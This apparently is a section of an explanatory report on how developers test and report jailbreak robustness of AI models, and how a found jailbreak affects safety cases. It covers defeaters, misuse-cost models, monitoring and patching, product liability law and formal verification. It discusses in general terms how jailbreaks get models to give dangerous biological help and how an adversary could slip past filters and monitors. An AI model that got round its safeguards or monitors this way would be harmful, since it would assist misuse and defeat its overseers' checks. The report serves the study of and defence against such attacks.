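In the system card for the same model, OpenAI calls it "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, based on offline tests, internal and external attempts to break the model, and new rounds of automated red teaming. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work. This check is useful but limited, because a new version of an old attack may still work, as it did against KataGo.

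Outside testers can have far more access than any attacker. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor it. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that testers could attack the others separately. Attackers without this access may be unable to find the same jailbreaks, but finding none would have been unusually strong evidence that the safeguards work. Describing the access, as OpenAI did here, lets readers judge how much either result shows.

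A result for one subject may not hold for another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that took AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, because companies concentrate their defences on a few dangers. A system card that reports only the well-defended subject can make a model look robust even if users soon get offensive answers from it on other subjects.

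Verbal summaries are the hardest to test. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of its new models was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". No jailbreak could have contradicted that summary, including the one that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 that month. Outsiders could have checked an estimate of how many hours or dollars an attack should take.

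### Proposals for better reporting

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each type of harm, including the threat model, what counts as a trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, and the adversary's success rates against safe and unsafe systems. Developers would also state the strongest claim that the test supports. They already have the data for most entries, but measuring the adversary's success rates would take new experiments. For harms too rare for any affordable test, developers would say so and name the other evidence they rely on, which belongs in the safety case.

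Chouldechova and colleagues ask for clear definitions of what a test measures, sample requests that actually break the rules, and the judge's error rates for each system and attack. Anthropic's 2026 framework rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. An attack success rate covers none of these, since it counts trivial and disastrous successes equally. But a severity rating doesn't replace the success rate either, because it doesn't show how hard the testers looked for jailbreaks.

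Kaur also wants companies to register their tests in advance, including the result that would change a decision. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about the biology tests of the models Anthropic released in November. The scores went up and Anthropic decided the models had not reached its next risk threshold, but he could not tell what score would have met it.

Testers can rarely fix a badly defined attack success rate afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success ambiguously and that the accompanying code leaves out the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the existing records lacked the necessary detail. A table listing the goal, system, attempt number and judge's verdict for every attempt would let readers calculate whichever rate they need, and could omit the attacks themselves.

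## What a found failure does to a safety case

Even with a carefully reported success rate, the developer must still decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The developer can justify that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK defence standard, which ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six British industries use safety cases, and adapts the method to advanced AI.

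### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that releasing an assistant will not add more than a stated amount of risk. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports the smallest. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a team that wants to show its testing is sound. The team argues that it can tell a right result from a wrong one, that its procedure is sound, and that it tests the same software it will ship. All of this could be true and the testing could still be unsound for some other reason, so the argument needs a side claim that nothing else threatens the testing. Writing down the side claim exposes an assumption the team would otherwise have left unstated.

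Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four types:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it could not do so given the measures around it, such as filters and monitoring.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

A search that gets a model to perform a dangerous task counts against an inability argument. A prompt that slips past a filter counts against a control argument, and one that makes the model break its developer's rules counts against a trustworthiness argument.

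### Defeaters

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any part of a safety case a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from the evidence to the claim.

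A single failure can damage a safety case in three ways. Suppose a program gets an assistant to give forbidden help. This rebuts any claim that the assistant never does so. If the answer also shows that the automatic judge has been marking harmful answers as safe, it undermines the earlier test results. And if the program took an hour to find what the human red team had missed in a month, the failure undercuts the inference that criminals will fail because the red team did.

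A developer can show that a defeater was mistaken, change the system or the safety case so that it no longer applies, or record it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts always remain, but the developer has to examine them and consciously decide to accept them. A safety case can therefore be sound with a known failure left in it, but only if the developer has considered the failure and given reasons for accepting it.

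Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe how this method treats a defeater that has not been refuted. A defeater that contradicts a claim makes the claim false. One that raises a vaguer doubt, or that nobody can settle either way, makes the claim unsupported. Every claim that depends on an unsupported claim is then unsupported too, up to the top-level claim.

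They also show how little doubt a long argument can bear. They took a small part of a safety case about hacking, with seven components that all had to hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the conclusion requires

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

confidence in each one. If a found failure lowers a single component to 80%, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 77%. Real components are seldom independent, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify figures as high as 99.3% for an AI system. The calculation still shows why a developer can't treat a failure in one corner of the case as a local problem.

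Recording a residual doubt requires estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is very hard for kinds of attack nobody has seen yet. A found failure is easier to assess, because testers can measure how often the attack works and how much help it gives.

A developer can abuse the method by declaring an unwelcome defeater unimportant. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that developers record the reason for each dismissal and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change. Counting resolved defeaters is a poor substitute for these records. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that reports the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. An automated search could produce fifty variants of one jailbreak, and a developer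 who blocked them all could report 50 out of 50 defeaters resolved after fixing a single problem.

### If the claim is that the model never helps

Suppose an automated search finds a prompt that gets an assistant to help with a dangerous biological procedure. The prompt works on almost any request of this kind, and a specialist confirms that the answers are about as useful as those of the same model without safeguards.

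If the safety case rests on the claim that the model never gives such help, this one prompt refutes the claim and the case fails, however much searching it took to find the prompt.

Few safety cases need to claim that a model never gives a harmful answer. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues say a safety case has to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. A model can meet that standard and still occasionally give a harmful answer. But they warn that users may together search harder than the testers did. Ten testers who spend 100 hours each search for 1,000 hours in total, while a million users who each spend one minute trying to get round a refusal search for almost 17,000. An automated adversary can help to close this gap because a developer can run it for as long as the budget allows, though it will not try everything that a million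 people would.

### If the claim is that help costs too much

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety case for a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. It estimates how long it takes to break the safeguards, and then how many attackers would give up, without claiming that the safeguards are unbreakable.

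Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get them answered. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as useful as the unprotected model's answer. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds the time they would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures. The result is *E*(*r*), the time an attacker loses to the safeguards while getting *r* requests answered.

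Someone with the unprotected model who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for the same requests. If *p* is the chance of causing the harm after a given time, then

*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*).

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *a* · *D* · (average of *p*(*T*) over all attackers),

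where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success and *T* is the time an attacker is willing to spend. The assistant's contribution to the risk is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all.

An invented example shows how a jailbreak changes this estimate. There are ten attempts a year. An attacker needs answers to 200 requests and can use ten answers a day. After using all 200, the attacker has a 4% chance of success. Nobody succeeds before then or without the assistant. The developer has promised to keep expected successes below 0.05 a year.

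| Situation | Days an attacker needs | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Safeguards cost 100 days | 120 | 5% | 0.02 |
| Jailbreak that takes 5 days to find | 25 | 45% | 0.18 |
| Jailbreak that takes 90 days to find | 110 | 6% | 0.024 |

The five-day jailbreak defeats the safety case but the 90-day one doesn't, even if the two prompts work equally well. The developer could record the 90-day jailbreak as an accepted risk. But if somebody publishes it, other attackers no longer have to search for it, and the risk rises to nearly 0.2.

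The model should use the time a novice would need to find the failure, which may be very different from the time the developer's search took. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A search by a program that only a large AI company could afford to train is little evidence of how long this person would take. But they also give the red team every resource a novice will have, including other AI models. Once a novice can rent an agent that searches for jailbreaks, a test by people working without one no longer supports the claim that the red team is more capable than the attackers.

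Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It makes several assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but an easy jailbreak might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. The approach also works badly for harms that take only a handful of requests, because the safeguards then have little chance to slow anyone down.

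### If the claim is that misuse is stopped in time

The same prompt does not contradict a claim that the company will notice misuse and stop it before much harm results. The company can test that claim by sending the prompt through the real system and checking whether the monitors flag it, how soon somebody reads the alert and how long a fix takes.

Barrett and colleagues discuss a claim of this sort about new kinds of cyberattack. Monitoring is supposed to detect a new kind within one day, after which the developer updates the safety case within five days and takes the system offline within one more, for a total of seven days. If detection takes three days in a trial with a found attack, the total is nine days and the seven-day claim is false.

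Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues allow the developer a month to respond, a figure they call arbitrary. That was fast enough in their simulation of a jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers needed time to use the model's help. A month would be far too slow for a harm that somebody could cause in a few days.

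In the invented example above, one unprotected month a year would raise the expected number of successes from 0.02 to roughly 0.035, still below the limit of 0.05. Three such months would raise it to about 0.065, which is over the limit. A safety case that relies on quick repair can therefore withstand any single jailbreak but fail if jailbreaks appear too often. The simulation and this calculation both assume that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers.

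The details of the search matter more for the detection claim than for the other claims. If the adversary trained against the monitors as well as the model, its prompt may get past both, which would seriously weaken the detection claim. If the testers switched the monitors off, the prompt is no evidence about detection until someone reruns it with them on.

### What a patch repairs

Blocking the prompt that a search found removes that counterexample, but the search result is still evidence about the system. If the search succeeded after ten hours, the system may have had one failure that was easy to find or a hundred that were each fairly hard to find. The fix solves the problem in the first case but leaves 99 failures in the second.

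Renewed search can tell these possibilities apart. Suppose that failures turn up at a steady rate, one every *m* hours on average. The chance that a search of *t* hours finds nothing is then

e^(−*t*/*m*).

If the fix left the rate at one failure every ten hours, the adversary would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing in another 30 hours. Thirty hours without a failure are therefore good evidence that the fix did more than remove one failure among many. To claim with the same confidence that a failure now takes at least 100 hours to find on average, the developer would need about 300 hours without one. These figures are rough, since a single discovery gives a poor estimate of *m*, and an adversary that learns does not find failures at a steady rate.

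Hours spent searching a repaired system for failures count towards its safety case only if the adversary can adapt to the repair. KataGo's defensive training stopped the original adversary but not a retrained one. The old version, with its known failure, can serve as a positive control for the new search.

Test results from before the fix also lose some of their value. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case in which a team had checked a tool for judging test results only against the previous version of a system. They conclude that the check was worthless for any requirements that had since changed. A patch that retrains a model may change its behaviour in unintended ways, so at least some of the tests that earlier found no failures need to be repeated.

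Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues suggest a way to test the patching process. When a red team finds a jailbreak, the developer makes many variations of it and gives each one to a different tester. The testers keep testing while the patches take effect. If most of the variations stop working, the patches generalise beyond the exact prompt. In their safety case, the developer also keeps the red team's prompts out of training, except through the same patching process that real users' jailbreaks would trigger, because the safeguards might otherwise learn to stop that particular team.

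Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a defeater should restore the earlier confidence or raise it. The answer plausibly depends on the repair. A developer who has found and removed the cause, then failed to break the system with a stronger search, knows more than before the failure was found. A developer who has only blocked the text that triggered the failure should be less confident than before, because the failure was a surprise and similar ones may remain.

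No amount of searching without finding a failure is enough to support a claim that the model never helps. For a claim about the cost of an attack, the developer needs to search only up to the stated cost, using attackers' tools. For a claim about detection, the developer needs to test the response again with an attack the staff have not seen.

### Which found failures the law counts

Regulators and courts have their own ways of deciding which failures a manufacturer must answer for, and several depend on what was "reasonably foreseeable".

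UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires the system not to cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Its guidance determines what is preventable by modelling a careful human driver, who needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a danger. If an automated search finds a lane change that this driver would have handled and the car did not, the failure counts, however many simulations the search took. A crash that no careful driver could have avoided does not count. This is close to the human-robustness standard that Tseng and colleagues proposed for Go, with an ordinary competent person as the measure. Deliberate attacks on a vehicle's software fall under UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to manage such risks.

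Product liability law compensates people for injuries, so a failure seen only in a laboratory gives nobody a claim for damages. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which includes software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use and any security requirements it has to meet. If an attacker later uses the laboratory failure to cause harm, the attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product.

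Manufacturers may have a defence if they can show that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A published search that found the defect makes this much harder to show. The relevant knowledge includes what emerges while the product is under the manufacturer's control, which can extend well beyond the sale for software that receives updates.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. A found failure with a cheap fix fits this test well. But federal courts do not let a claimant use a repair made after an injury as proof that the product was defective, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. An engineer assessing the product has no reason to ignore the repair.

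The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, even if no one has been injured. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. Under this code, a developer can't dismiss a failure merely because a program had to search for it. The code does limit which harms matter, so a prompt that elicits help with a biological weapon counts, but one that produces a rude poem does not.

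The code largely lets each company set its own criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable. It also asks companies to justify a release and to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company that does this carefully will have listed some of the defeaters of its own safety case before anyone finds them.

### Proof instead of search

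A mathematical proof about a program can cover every input. If it is valid, no search, however large, will find a counterexample to the statement it proves. Until recently, such proofs took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. One of the proofs shows that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

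The guarantee covers only the proved statement. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, but most people run these libraries on other types, as Anthropic notes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for the more widely used x86 processors. That proof assumes a particular processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program.

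Automated testing remains useful for checking what lies outside the proof. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that ran a formally proved program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover. The specification, which says what the program is supposed to do, can also be wrong, as in the careless Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore recommends testing specifications too, including with automated search.

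Writing the specification is also a large part of the difficulty with language models. Nobody has a definition of "help that would be useful to a terrorist" as exact as the definition of a memory error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that formal translations of ordinary-language rules are usually well formed but often change their meaning. A proof based on a translation that changed the meaning would offer false assurance.

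The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

prompts of just 20 fragments. Proofs about ordinary programs avoid this by using the program's structure to treat huge groups of inputs together. Researchers don't yet know how to do that for arbitrary text going into a large language model.

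Some recent work proves narrower things. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives formal limits on the probability that a model produces harmful output, but only for one fixed prompt and as judged by a given classifier. *BEAVER* (2025) argues that sound verification of a model's whole output distribution is already practical, which would be a real advance because sampling can miss rare answers. However, each output distribution is specific to one prompt, and an adversary's main freedom is to choose a different prompt.

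Developers can already prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes such proofs among the evidence for a safety case, provided that what the developer verified matches the system in use. For example, a developer might prove that the program handling an assistant's messages never sends a file to an address the user has not approved, whatever the model writes. An adversary could still trick the model into trying to send one, but the claim would survive because it does not depend on the model's behaviour. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question is harder to contain this way, because the software would have to recognise from the text alone that the answer is harmful.
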